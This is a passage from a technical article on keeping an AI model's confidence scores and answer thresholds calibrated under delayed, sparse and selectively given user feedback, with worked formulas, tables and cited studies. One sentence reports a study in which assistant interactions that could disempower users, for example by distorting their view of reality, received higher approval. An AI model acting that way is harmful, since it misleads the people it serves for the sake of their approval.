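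With β at 0.75 on the rewritten prompts, increasing the number of available thresholds from 8 to 64 reduced the average set from 5.75 categories to 2.99 and lowered coverage from 77.6% to 72.1%. Requests count as misses in these coverage figures, so coverage among the sets shown was higher, at about 82% with 8 thresholds and 76% with 64.

The guarantee was of little use on a stream this short, because it ensured coverage of only 54% with 8 thresholds and 48% with 64, less than the classifier's accuracy without prediction sets. At similar coverage, ACI produced smaller sets than OCPQ, but ACI received every label and started with 2,141 labelled ordinary prompts. The gap was small given how few labels OCPQ used.

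Each of these streams contained only one kind of prompt in random order, so the test shows how well OCPQ works when a model is already unreliable, but not how well it adapts to a change. A separate image test switched from clean to corrupted pictures after 10,000 of 30,000 rounds. Coverage dropped at the switch and soon recovered.

### Should the system choose which labels to request?

Skalse and colleagues show that an operator with a limited budget can't improve their worst-case bound by requesting labels more often for difficult questions. The bound includes the sum of 1/ε over all rounds, where ε is the request rate. For a fixed budget, this sum is smallest when ε is constant. Suppose the budget allows 100 requests in 10,000 rounds. A constant rate of 1% gives a sum of 1 million. A rate of 1.9% for half the rounds and 0.1% for the rest uses the same budget but gives a sum of about 5.3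 million, because each label requested at the 0.1% rate represents 1,000 rounds.

This result concerns the bound, so an adaptive rule may still do better on real data. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) shows how many labels such a rule can save. The system combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts, which could be models judging whether an answer is right. It is most likely to request a label when the experts disagree. If the weighted share of experts predicting yes is x, the chance of a request is about 4x(1 − x). That is 100% for an even split, 36% for a 90–10 split and 4% for a 99–1 split.

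The method has the same regret bound as a system that gets every label. If one expert is better than all the others in every round by an average margin of Δ, the method needs only about √T/Δ² labels over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and a margin of 0.1, that is 100,000 labels. But in the worst case, any method needs a number of labels proportional to T to achieve the best possible regret, and requesting them at random is optimal.

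The saving relies on the same expert staying best, which drift can prevent. A system that requests feedback when models disagree can also miss facts that have changed. If a company removes single sign-on from a plan and every model still gives the old answer, the system rarely checks that answer because the models agree. Castro and colleagues add a small minimum request rate to their rule, but with six experts and a million rounds, that is about one request every 800 rounds.

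### How long a drop in accuracy stays hidden

A better update rule can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose an assistant's accuracy suddenly falls from 90%. The operator checks a random share of answers and raises an alarm if a batch of new verdicts contains too many errors. The alarm should have at most a 1% chance of going off if accuracy is still 90%, and about a 90% chance of catching the drop. The binomial distribution gives approximately the following numbers.

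| Accuracy falls to | Verdicts needed | Rounds at a 10% verdict rate | At 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3,200 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 320,000 | 3.2 million |
| 85% | 570 | 5,700 | 11,400 | 57,000 | 570,000 |
| 80% | 170 | 1,700 | 3,400 | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| 70% | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

These figures assume that the batch starts exactly when accuracy falls. If it also includes older verdicts, detection takes longer. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day and gets verdicts on 1% of them would need about half a day to detect a fall to 70%, almost six days for a fall to 85% and 32 days for a fall to 88%.

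Small drops in accuracy can cause more wrong answers than large ones before they are detected. When 1% of answers receive a verdict, a drop to 70% causes about 1,000 extra wrong answers before the alarm, while a drop to 88% causes about 6,400. Halving the size of a drop roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed to detect it, so the number of extra wrong answers about doubles.

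## What happens when verdicts arrive late?

The verdict on an answer may arrive only after the system has answered many other questions. A lawyer files a brief with a citation that an assistant supplied, and weeks later the other side finds that the case doesn't exist. A programmer accepts a suggested function that passes its tests but fails in production a month later. An expert gets to a medical question only after several days. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, mention two similar cases outside question answering. Doctors may learn the outcome of a decision only at a follow-up visit, and a customer may buy a product up to a month after seeing an ad for it.

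The effect of a late verdict on the update rules depends on the delay in rounds, not days. If an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, a verdict that takes a week arrives 70,000 answers later.

### What to store with each pending answer

Suppose the assistant shows a prediction set built with a threshold of 0.70. Two weeks later an expert identifies the correct answer, which scored 0.75 and so was left out of the set. If the threshold has since risen to 0.80, comparing the score with the current threshold would wrongly record a success. The long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) depends on counting actual misses, so the operator has to store the candidates' scores and the threshold used with each pending answer. Recomputing the scores later isn't safe, because the supplier may have changed the model.

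To update a Platt calibrator from a late verdict, the operator needs only the raw confidence of the answer shown. The calibrator's parameters, a and b, don't affect whether that answer is right, so the operator can compute the correction from their current values when the verdict arrives.

### Why the threshold overshoots

The simplest way to handle late verdicts is to apply each one to the current threshold as soon as it arrives. With quantile tracking, this pooled update is

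$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta \sum_{s\,:\,s+d_s=t} (\text{err}_s - \alpha),$$

where $d_s$ is the delay of the verdict on round s. If three verdicts arrive in the same round, all three move the threshold at once.

When verdicts arrive late, the system repeats a mistake until the first correction arrives, then corrects it once for every repetition. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the target error rate is 10%. A change in the questions then raises the score of every correct answer to 0.78, so the sets are too small. Assume verdicts from before the change cancel out.

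| Delay | Step size | Misses | Highest threshold | Rounds with every candidate in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 20 rounds | 0.05 | 22 | 1.69 | 154 |
| 20 rounds | 0.025 | 24 | 1.24 | 107 |

Without delay, two misses raise the threshold to 0.79 and the misses stop. With a delay of 20 rounds, 21 sets miss before the first correction takes effect, and one more misses before the threshold is high enough. All 22 corrections still arrive, each raising the threshold by 0.045. Each success lowers it by only 0.005, so users get sets containing every candidate for about 150 rounds. Halving the step size reduces the overshoot but allows two more misses.

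Even so, the long-run error rate approaches the target. Wang and Simeone prove that if scores lie between 0 and B and no verdict takes more than $d_{\max}$ rounds, the gap between the error rate and the target is at most

$$\frac{B}{\eta T} + \frac{d_{\max}+1}{T}.$$

The proof extends the one for ACI. Once the threshold is above B, every new set contains all candidates and can't miss. Only answers that were already pending can raise it further, and there are at most $d_{\max}+1$ of them. The same argument bounds how far the threshold can fall below zero.

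With B = 1, a step size of 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.002 without delay and 0.102 with a maximum delay of 1,000 rounds. At a 10% target, the bound with delay therefore allows an error rate of up to about 20%. For the assistant that waits a week, the delay term falls to 0.01 only after seven million rounds, or nearly two years. A smaller step size doesn't help, because it leaves the delay term unchanged and increases the other term.

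### Delayed ACI as several interleaved sequences

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) avoid piling corrections onto one threshold. They study forecasts whose outcomes all become known after the same delay of τ rounds. Their rule keeps each pending set in a queue together with its working level, the error level that ACI uses to choose the threshold. When the outcome arrives, the rule corrects that stored level and uses the result for the next set:

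$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a delay of five rounds, the level in round 6 depends on round 1 and not on rounds 2 to 5. The stream therefore splits into five sequences, each equivalent to ordinary ACI without delay.

| Sequence | Rounds | Result in its first round | Level in its second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 6, 11, 16, ... | Miss | 0.091 |
| 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17, ... | Success | 0.101 |
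| 3 | 3, 8, 13, 18, ... | Success | 0.101 |
| 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, ... | Miss | 0.091 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 20, ... | Success | 0.101 |

The levels start at 0.100, with a step size of 0.01 and a target of 10%. If the set in round 6 succeeds, sequence 1's level moves to 0.092 for round 11. If the first five sets had all missed, every sequence's level would have moved to 0.091. A pooled update would have lowered a single level five times, to 0.055.

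This protection against overshoot has two disadvantages. The customer in round 6 gets a more cautious set than the customer in round 7, even if they ask the same question. Each sequence also learns from only a fifth of the verdicts. If all the sequences start at the same level $\alpha_1$, El Halabi and Brandt's bound on the long-run error gap is τ times the one for ordinary ACI:

$$\tau \cdot \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

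In the example this is 455/T, so guaranteeing an error rate within 0.01 of the target takes 45,500 rounds instead of 9,100.

For long delays, pooling has a much better guarantee than splitting the rounds into separate sequences. If an operator used quantile tracking with a step size of 0.05 and split 10,000 rounds into about 1,000 sequences, each sequence would get only ten rounds and have a bound of 2.1, which rules out nothing. The pooled bound for the same delay was 0.102.

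The same technique works for other methods. Skalse and colleagues use it to extend OCPQ, their method for buying labels, to delays of up to n rounds by running n copies in turn. With a million rounds and a delay of 1,000, each copy handles 1,000 rounds, so the largest expected shortfall in coverage rises from 3.7 to 37 percentage points, the same as for a stream of only 1,000 rounds.

### How long do past errors stay informative?

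A verdict that arrives after 20 rounds is nearly as good as an immediate one if conditions change over thousands of rounds, and nearly useless if they change every five. El Halabi and Brandt express this as a ratio,

$$r = \frac{\tau}{L},$$

where L is the memory length, the number of rounds over which the correlation between past and future conditions falls to about 37% of its initial value.

In the simplest simulation, each forecast error is a fixed share φ of the previous error plus random noise. The correlation between errors k rounds apart is $\varphi^k$, so the memory length is $L = -1/\ln\varphi$, or 19.5 rounds when φ is 0.95. With a delay of five rounds, the ratio of delay to memory length, r, is 0.26 and the correlation is 0.77. With a delay of 40 rounds, r is 2.1 and the correlation falls to 0.13.

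They tested delayed ACI on several kinds of simulated error, with delays of 1 to 40 rounds and a 10% target. They scored the intervals by their width plus a penalty for misses. For each kind of error, they varied the memory length and checked whether r predicted the score better than the delay alone. The table shows how much the variation between scores shrank when they grouped the results by r instead of delay.

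| Simulated errors | Reduction in variation |
|---|---|
| Part of each error carries over to the next | 79% |
| Large errors cluster in turbulent periods | 46% |
| Random switches between small and large errors | 27% |
| Random switches in the average error | 9% |
| Random switches in both | 10% |

The ratio worked well for carried-over errors. When r was well below 1, large step sizes gave the best scores, and delayed ACI usually scored better than on independent errors. Near r = 1 this advantage disappeared and the best step size fell sharply. With the most persistent errors, however, coverage fell to between 83% and 86% in some of the best-scoring cases, so the score alone is not a reliable guide.

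The ratio was moderately useful for turbulent periods but showed no clear turning point, and for random switches it barely predicted overall performance. When El Halabi and Brandt scaled the intervals to the current size of the errors, though, the ratio predicted well whether the scaling still helped after the delay. These tests assumed perfect knowledge of the current error size, which an operator wouldn't have.

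Delay made no difference when errors were independent, because past errors then contain no information about the next one. Sudden permanent changes have no memory length, so the ratio doesn't apply to them. After such a change, coverage generally dropped further with longer delays, but recovery did not always take longer. After the largest jump in the average error, coverage took 131 rounds to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. El Halabi and Brandt chose the step size separately for each delay, and the larger steps they chose for the longest delays may explain the faster recovery.

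All these errors were simulated numbers, so the percentages don't carry over to a language model, but the comparison of time scales still applies. If a faulty software release makes an assistant's answers unreliable for three days and verdicts take two weeks, the corrections arrive long after the repair and make the system more cautious about questions it now answers well.

Delay also weakens the theoretical guarantee for a typical round. In ACI's analysis, the bound on the typical gap between the chance of a miss and the target depends on how much the correct level changes before the correction takes effect. Suppose the correct level usually moves by 0.0001 in one round and by 0.005 in 50, and the chance of a miss changes as fast as the level. With the best step size for each case, El Halabi and Brandt's bound gives a typical gap of at most 0.12 for a delay of one round and 0.32 for a delay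 of 50, and both are too loose to be much use at a 10% target.

### When the operator can follow only a few answers

Following up an answer may take an expert's time or a place in a monitoring queue. If verdicts take about 30 rounds and the operator can keep only four cases open, most answers will never get a verdict. Always following the four latest answers would work poorly because the system would drop almost every case before its verdict arrived.

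Wang and Simeone's method, capacity-aware online conformal risk control (CA-OCRC), assigns each answer a random tracking time. If one of the K tracking places is free, the answer holds it until the verdict arrives or the time runs out. The method doesn't track sets that are empty or contain everything, because their outcome is already known.

Late verdicts are more likely to be lost than early ones, so the method applies inverse probability weighting, based on the probability that tracking lasts long enough for the verdict to arrive. If the operator also knows the distribution of delays, the method can stop tracking before the longest possible delay and apply a further weight to account for verdicts that would have arrived after tracking stops.

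An operator who knows only the maximum delay should select answers with a fixed probability and track each selected answer for that long. If the system has places to track eight answers at once and the maximum delay is 100 rounds, tracking one answer in 25 fills at most four places on average. Tracking more answers would bring in more verdicts, but the places would fill up more often, and the weights don't correct for answers that go untracked because no place is free. Tracking fewer answers gives each verdict more weight, so the threshold moves in larger jumps.

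If the operator can track K answers at a time, the gap between the expected error rate and the target is at most

$$\frac{B}{\eta T} + (2e+1)\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{T}\right)^{K/(K+1)}.$$

With a maximum delay of 100 and a million rounds, the power in this formula is 0.01 for one place and 0.0006 for four, compared with 0.0001 for tracking everything. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few places. Wang and Simeone show that on the order of ln(T/d_max) places, about nine here, are enough to match the rate of unlimited tracking. If delays are independent and the operator knows their distribution, the mean delay replaces the maximum in the formula, and the constant changes.

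### Question answering with simulated delays

Wang and Simeone tested the method on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, using an older system that finds passages and extracts candidate answers from them. The loss for each set of answers was one minus the highest word overlap between an answer in the set and a reference answer, and the target was an average loss of 0.3. They simulated delays with a mean of 30 rounds and a maximum of 100, and repeated the test 1,000 times.

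With unlimited tracking, the loss approached the target quickly. A baseline that tracked only the K latest answers received almost no verdicts when K was 1, 2 or 4, and its loss stayed near 1. It needed a K of at least 16 to approach the target. CA-OCRC converged faster when it could track more answers at once. The version that knew the distribution of delays was the fastest when tracking two or four answers, and with 32 its sets were almost as small as with unlimited tracking.

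A simpler version matched the tracking times to the distribution of delays but ignored how many places were available. It would have needed about 24 places on average, so with one or two it missed many verdicts, and its final loss was well above the target.

The results were much better than the guarantee. With four places and 3,610 rounds, the delay term is 0.37 in the worst-case bound, which is larger than the target, and 0.085 for the version that knows the distribution. Both guarantees also rely on a set that always contains a correct answer, which in this experiment was the set of all texts up to a certain length. No assistant could show that set to a user, so a real system would have to abstain instead.

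The delays in this test were independent of one another, but a backlog or a holiday delays many verdicts at once. Wang and Simeone simulated such runs of long delays in an image test with four places. The version designed for independent delays ended with nearly twice the target loss when the runs were long. The version that used only the maximum delay stayed close to the target but produced larger sets than unlimited tracking did.

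### Consumer complaints with staggered labels

Labels for questions asked on the same day may arrive on different days. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their method for choosing decisions that minimize losses. They used 203,357 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2019 to mid-2024, about 100 a day. A small language model, Kev-4B, estimated the chance that the company would pay the customer, and the system decided which complaints to flag for review.

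The database doesn't record when a company closed a complaint. Wang and colleagues therefore assumed that the label arrived 15 days after the complaint went to the company, or 60 days if the company responded late. They stored the scores, candidate sets and chosen level for each complaint and updated the system when its label arrived.

All complaints from one day share the same settings and together produce one full update. If 90 of a day's 100 labels arrive after 15 days, the system averages their errors and takes 90% of a normal step. When the other ten arrive, it takes the remaining 10%. To limit overshoot, Wang and colleagues also capped the step size at 0.5 divided by the delay in days. For a 15-day delay, this lowered the coverage correction's step size from 0.05 to 0.033.

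Coverage was 90.0%, which matched the target. With a loss of 1 for each unnecessary flag and 9 for each missed payment case, the average loss was 0.202, compared with 0.212 for decisions based on ordinary ACI with the same delays.

A timely response may be only an interim one, so the test may have used some labels before anyone could have known them. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with every label delayed by 60 days and a smaller step size. Coverage was still 90.0% and the average loss was 0.201. When a missed payment case had a loss of 19 instead of 9, the longer delay raised the average loss only from 0.308 to 0.317.

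Slow drift probably explains why the extra delay did so little harm. The share of complaints that led to a payment fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2024, so two-month-old labels were still informative. The guarantee alone does not imply such a small effect, because it only limits the coverage error in the 60-day test to about 11 percentage points.

### Why "no complaint yet" doesn't mean "correct"

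While waiting, an operator can't tell a late verdict from one that will never come. Tu and Giesecke use a separate marker for whether an outcome has arrived, so that their method doesn't treat a missing stock return as a return of zero. A help assistant needs a similar marker to keep "pending" distinct from "right" and "wrong".

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Users report 20 of the errors within a day and 40 more within a month, and never report the other 40. An operator who counts unreported answers as correct would calculate an error rate of 2% after a day and 6% after a month, although the true rate is 10%.

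| Time since the answers | Errors reported | Apparent error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20 | 2% | 10% |
| One month | 60 | 6% | 10% |
| One year | 60 | 6% | 10% |

Counting answers as correct when nobody complains within a day does more damage when the resulting error rate drives an update rule. If adaptive conformal inference (ACI) has a 10% target and 10% of its sets miss, but users report only a fifth of errors within a day, the recorded error rate is 2% and ACI makes the sets smaller. If the reporting rate stays the same, the recorded error rate reaches 10% only when half of all sets miss. The guarantee still holds for the recorded errors, but not for the real ones.

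Leaving answers without feedback pending avoids these false successes, but the early verdicts may still be unrepresentative. Angry customers may complain at once, while confirmation that an answer worked takes weeks. The complaint data had a related problem, because cases closed as "untimely response" counted as unpaid and their labels arrived late. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors the miss rate of systems that answer from retrieved documents, proves that its guarantee still holds with late labels if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes. The proof also requires the misses to be independent of one another and doesn't cover a system that adapts while labels are pending.

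An operator can use past delays to estimate how many complaints are still to come. In the example, a third of all complaints arrive within a day, so an operator who receives 20 on the first day can estimate 60 in total. Waiting longer does not reveal the 40 errors that nobody reports.

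## How does it matter which answers users choose to check?

An operator can estimate accuracy from the verdicts users give, even if users never report most errors, if the judged answers resemble the rest. The judged answers may differ from the rest because users choose which answers to look up and which to rate, and their reasons may depend on whether an answer is wrong.

### How often users rate or check answers

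Few users click the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analyzed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, rated fewer than 2% of the reports it wrote.

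Users also reveal their opinion of an answer in what they type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of the developers' prompts, and its labels matched human judgments in 75% of a sample. About 7% of all prompts were negative and 1% were positive, perhaps because only a bad answer needs a follow-up. An operator who judged answers only by these positive and negative prompts would conclude that just one in eight was right. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in two public collections of chat logs.

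Button ratings may be unrepresentative too, because people may be more likely to rate answers they find very good or very bad. Approval also depends on more than accuracy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that interactions with an AI assistant got higher approval ratings when they had more potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting the user's view of reality.

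Far more people say they check answers than ever rate them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. In that survey, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) asked a sample of the US public an open question, and 75% of the 890 people who gave a usable answer said they checked at least sometimes. In another survey, *Alignment Debt* (2025), the figure was 84.6%.

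Some surveys found much less checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content, and a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted the output without checking it. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap, since someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully claim to check "some of the time".

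An operator needs to know what share of answers users check, and the evidence suggests that it is low. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even then, the highest click rate on sources was only about 12%, for ChatGPT. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) reports that 52% of employees who used an AI assistant for personnel questions said they never or rarely clicked its sources.

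### Who checks, and what prompts them

Checking seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while answering six factual questions. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. 82 people consulted a source other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking.

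People probably check answers less often in everyday use than these participants did, because the participants earned a bonus for accuracy and had a search button on the page. Yazan and colleagues also found that frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more, so the people who ask the most questions may check the smallest share of the answers.

Whether users check an answer also depends on its topic and how it looks. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% of people said high stakes prompted them to double-check. In the one by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude produced a finished item such as a document or a program, although they may have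 tested it outside the chat.

Displayed confidence can change both how much people check and which answers they pick. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words.

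The step-by-step scores lowered the share of answers that people looked up on the web from 34% to 25%, and people followed fewer links. The single score and the shading had no significant effect on either. With step-by-step scores, participants searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the correct ones. In the group without uncertainty information, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If every search in the step-by-step group had led to a verdict, the recorded accuracy would have been 32%, while the actual accuracy was 50%.

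The wording used to express uncertainty may also affect which answers users check. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to verify an answer themselves.

Even if users check right and wrong answers equally often, they may report one more often than the other. Suppose they check 40% of both right and wrong answers and always judge them correctly. If 10% of those who find an error complain and 1% of those who confirm an answer click thumbs-up, then 4% of wrong answers get feedback but only 0.4% of correct ones do.

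### Checking at random, by confidence or by correctness

Statisticians and computer scientists call this difficulty the selective labels problem, which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors formalized in 2017. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that a model that learns from released defendants therefore estimates the risk among people whom a judge chose to release, not among all defendants. Likewise, a calibrator that learns from users' verdicts estimates accuracy on the answers that users chose to judge.

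The error in that estimate depends on how users choose which answers to check. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6, and both scores match the actual accuracy. Then 450 of the answers at 0.9 and 300 of those at 0.6 are correct, so overall accuracy is 75%. The table shows the accuracy an operator would record on average.

| Which answers get a verdict | Recorded accuracy at 0.9 | Recorded accuracy at 0.6 | Recorded accuracy overall |
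|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all answers, at random | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| 2% of answers at 0.9 and 10% at 0.6 | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| 2% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones | 64% | 23% | 38% |

When checking depends only on confidence, all answers at 0.9 have the same chance of a verdict, so the judged ones are a random sample of that level. A calibrator that treats each level separately therefore stays unbiased. The overall figure is wrong because answers at 0.6 supply 50 of the 60 verdicts. This also distorts a single threshold that relies on the overall error rate, as happened when staff checked billing and technical questions at different rates. Users rarely check answers at 0.9, and with only ten verdicts there, the recorded accuracy is typically off by about 9 percentage points.

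When the chance that a user checks an answer depends on whether it is correct, accuracy among the judged answers differs from true accuracy at every confidence level as well as overall. In the example, the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, but the model looks severely overconfident in the operator's records.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, compared these kinds of selection in simulations of a medical prediction model. Each simulation had 10,000 cases, and the model's probabilities were exactly right by design. Its true accuracy was 75%, but the measured accuracy fell to 63% when the outcomes of hard cases were more likely to become known, and rose to 85% when the outcomes of easy cases were. The calibration estimates stayed correct both times, though some confidence levels had little data. When cases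 without the predicted condition were twice as likely to have a known outcome as cases with it, the model wrongly appeared to overestimate risk. The reverse selection made it appear to underestimate risk.

If users choose which answers to check based only on the model's confidence, the recorded accuracy at each confidence level is unbiased. Users of a real assistant may also respond to things that the calibrator ignores, such as the topic. Suppose half the answers given with 0.9 confidence are about billing and are right 95% of the time, while the other half are technical and right 85% of the time. If users judge 2% of the billing answers and 10% of the technical ones, without knowing which are wrong, the recorded accuracy at 0.9 is 87% instead of 90%.

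### How much the records distort accuracy

A short formula gives the size of the distortion when checking depends on correctness. Let θ be the true accuracy, c the chance that a correct answer gets a verdict and w the chance that a wrong one does. The recorded accuracy is

$$\frac{\theta c}{\theta c + (1-\theta)w}.$$

If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and users give verdicts on 10% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones, the operator receives 20 verdicts on wrong answers and 16 on correct ones. The recorded accuracy is 16/36, or 44%, although the true accuracy is 80%.

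The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of correct answers per wrong one:

$$\text{recorded odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{c}{w}.$$

Here the true odds are 4, and multiplying by 0.02/0.10 gives odds of 0.8, or 44% again. The formula also closely matches the simulation by Corbin and colleagues. The condition was present in 75% of the cases in which the model predicted it, so the true odds were 3. Positive outcomes were half as likely to become known as negative ones, so the formula gives odds of 1.5, or 60%. The simulation gave 61%.

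Platt scaling can't be used to detect this kind of bias, because it can fit the bias exactly. Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the logit, as the parameter b does. With c/w at 0.2, a Platt calibrator that starts with perfect scores would learn a = 1 and b = ln 0.2 = −1.61. Its scores would then match the accuracy of the judged answers at every level but be too low for the answers as a whole. An assistant with a threshold of 0.75 would show only answers with a true chance of being right of at least 94%.

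### Where a threshold settles

The same imbalance affects a threshold that moves only when a verdict arrives. Let e be the share of shown answers that are wrong. In quantile tracking, a judged error raises the threshold for showing answers by η(1 − α), and a judged success lowers it by ηα. The average movement per answer shown is therefore

$$\eta\,[\,e\,w\,(1-\alpha) - (1-e)\,c\,\alpha\,].$$

The threshold settles where this is zero, which happens when

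$$e = \frac{\alpha c}{\alpha c + (1-\alpha)w}.$$

Suppose the target error rate is 10%. If users judge 10% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones, the true error rate settles at 0.002/(0.002 + 0.09), or 2.2%. If they instead judge 1% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, it settles at 0.005/(0.005 + 0.009), or 36%.

Suppose the model's confidence scores are accurate and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

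| Wrong answers judged | Correct answers judged | Recorded error rate | True error rate | Threshold | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.2% | 0.96 | 4% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 36% | 0.29 | 71% |

The recorded error rate is on target in every row, so the operator has no sign that anything is wrong. An assistant whose users mostly report errors becomes nearly useless, and one whose users mostly praise good answers gives a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't help. If users responded twice as often to right and wrong answers alike, the ratio of c to w would stay the same, and the threshold would reach the same wrong value sooner.

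These examples use large differences in reporting, but smaller ones matter too. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people shown step-by-step scores searched for wrong answers about 2.2 times as often as for correct ones. If each search had produced a verdict, a threshold with a 10% target would settle at a true error rate of 4.9%. Asta's users had a higher click rate on links in reports that a language model rated as high quality (5.5%) than in low-quality ones (3.8%). If clicks were verdicts and low quality meant wrong, the true error rate would settle at 14%.

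The formula assumes that users' reporting habits don't change when the threshold moves, and that some threshold achieves the required error rate. If no threshold does, the threshold moves to one end of its range, where the assistant shows either every answer or none.

### Counting silence as approval

An operator who wants more data might count every answer without a complaint as correct. This is worse than skipping the unjudged answers. Only reported errors now count as errors, so the recorded error rate is ew, and the threshold settles where

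$$e = \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

If users report half of all errors, holding the recorded error rate at a 10% target leads to a true error rate of 20%. If they report a tenth of errors, the recorded rate reaches 10% only when every answer shown is wrong.

At or below that reporting rate, the threshold keeps falling as long as any shown answer is right. With a step size of 0.05 and reports on 5% of errors, it falls by an average of 0.0025 to 0.005 per round, depending on how many answers are wrong. A threshold of 0.70 would reach zero within about 140 to 280 rounds, after which the assistant would show every answer. Clicks from the users who report 10% of errors and approve 2% of correct answers brought the true error rate down to 2.2% when the operator skipped unjudged rounds, but the same clicks lower the threshold to zero if the operator counts silence as approval.

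The proof behind adaptive conformal inference (ACI) doesn't prevent this, because it relies on every empty set counting as a miss.

The fall also delays recovery. Suppose a quarter of all answers are wrong and the threshold keeps falling for 10,000 rounds after it reaches zero, ending near −44. If every answer then started to get an accurate verdict, the threshold would need about 5,800 rounds to climb back to zero. A floor at zero avoids this delay, but the assistant still shows every answer until the verdicts improve.

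Real feedback rates are far below one in ten. The Google developers rated 0.6% of turns. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down, counting silence as approval would give a recorded error rate of only 0.6%, so a threshold that targets any higher error rate would keep loosening.

### When displayed confidence decides who checks

A calibrator that learns from users can influence the feedback it receives, because the confidence it displays may change which answers users check. Their verdicts on those answers then determine the next confidence it displays.

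The evidence for the first half of this loop is mixed. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, several of whom said they would use displayed confidence to decide whether to check an answer. One said it would show "how much research I should put in myself", and another took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer. Their experiment with 5,151 people measured trust and perceived accuracy but not checking. In the medical experiment, the single overall score, the kind of number a calibrator produces, did not significantly change how often people checked. Displays that break an answer into steps may affect checking more. None of these studies traced the whole loop with a live calibrator.

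Suppose the displayed confidence strongly influences which answers users check. In a group of answers that are right 70% of the time, users give a thumbs-up to 2% of the correct ones, whatever confidence the assistant displays. They report 4% of the errors when the displayed confidence is below 0.8, but only 0.5% when it is 0.8 or higher, because fewer of them look for mistakes. Out of 10,000 answers, the operator would get these verdicts.

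| Displayed confidence | Thumbs-up on 7,000 correct answers | Reports on 3,000 wrong answers | Recorded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 140 | 15 | 90% |
| 0.54 | 140 | 120 | 54% |

The calibrator can settle at 0.90 or 0.54 because the feedback it receives at each score matches that score, but the correct value is 0.70. If it starts at 0.90, it stays there because its users rarely report errors. If it starts at 0.70, it drifts down to 0.54. If reporting changed gradually with the score, there might be only one resting point, but it would be correct only if users judged right and wrong answers equally often at that score.

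The loop does less damage if displayed confidence changes how many answers users check but not whether they favor right or wrong ones. The recorded accuracy then remains unbiased, but high scores, which most need checking, get the fewest verdicts. After a sudden change in accuracy, a running average with a step size of 0.04 needs 17 verdicts to move halfway to the new value. If users judge 10% of the answers displayed with 0.6 confidence and 1% of those displayed with 0.95, that takes 170 answers at 0.6 and 1,700 at 0.95.

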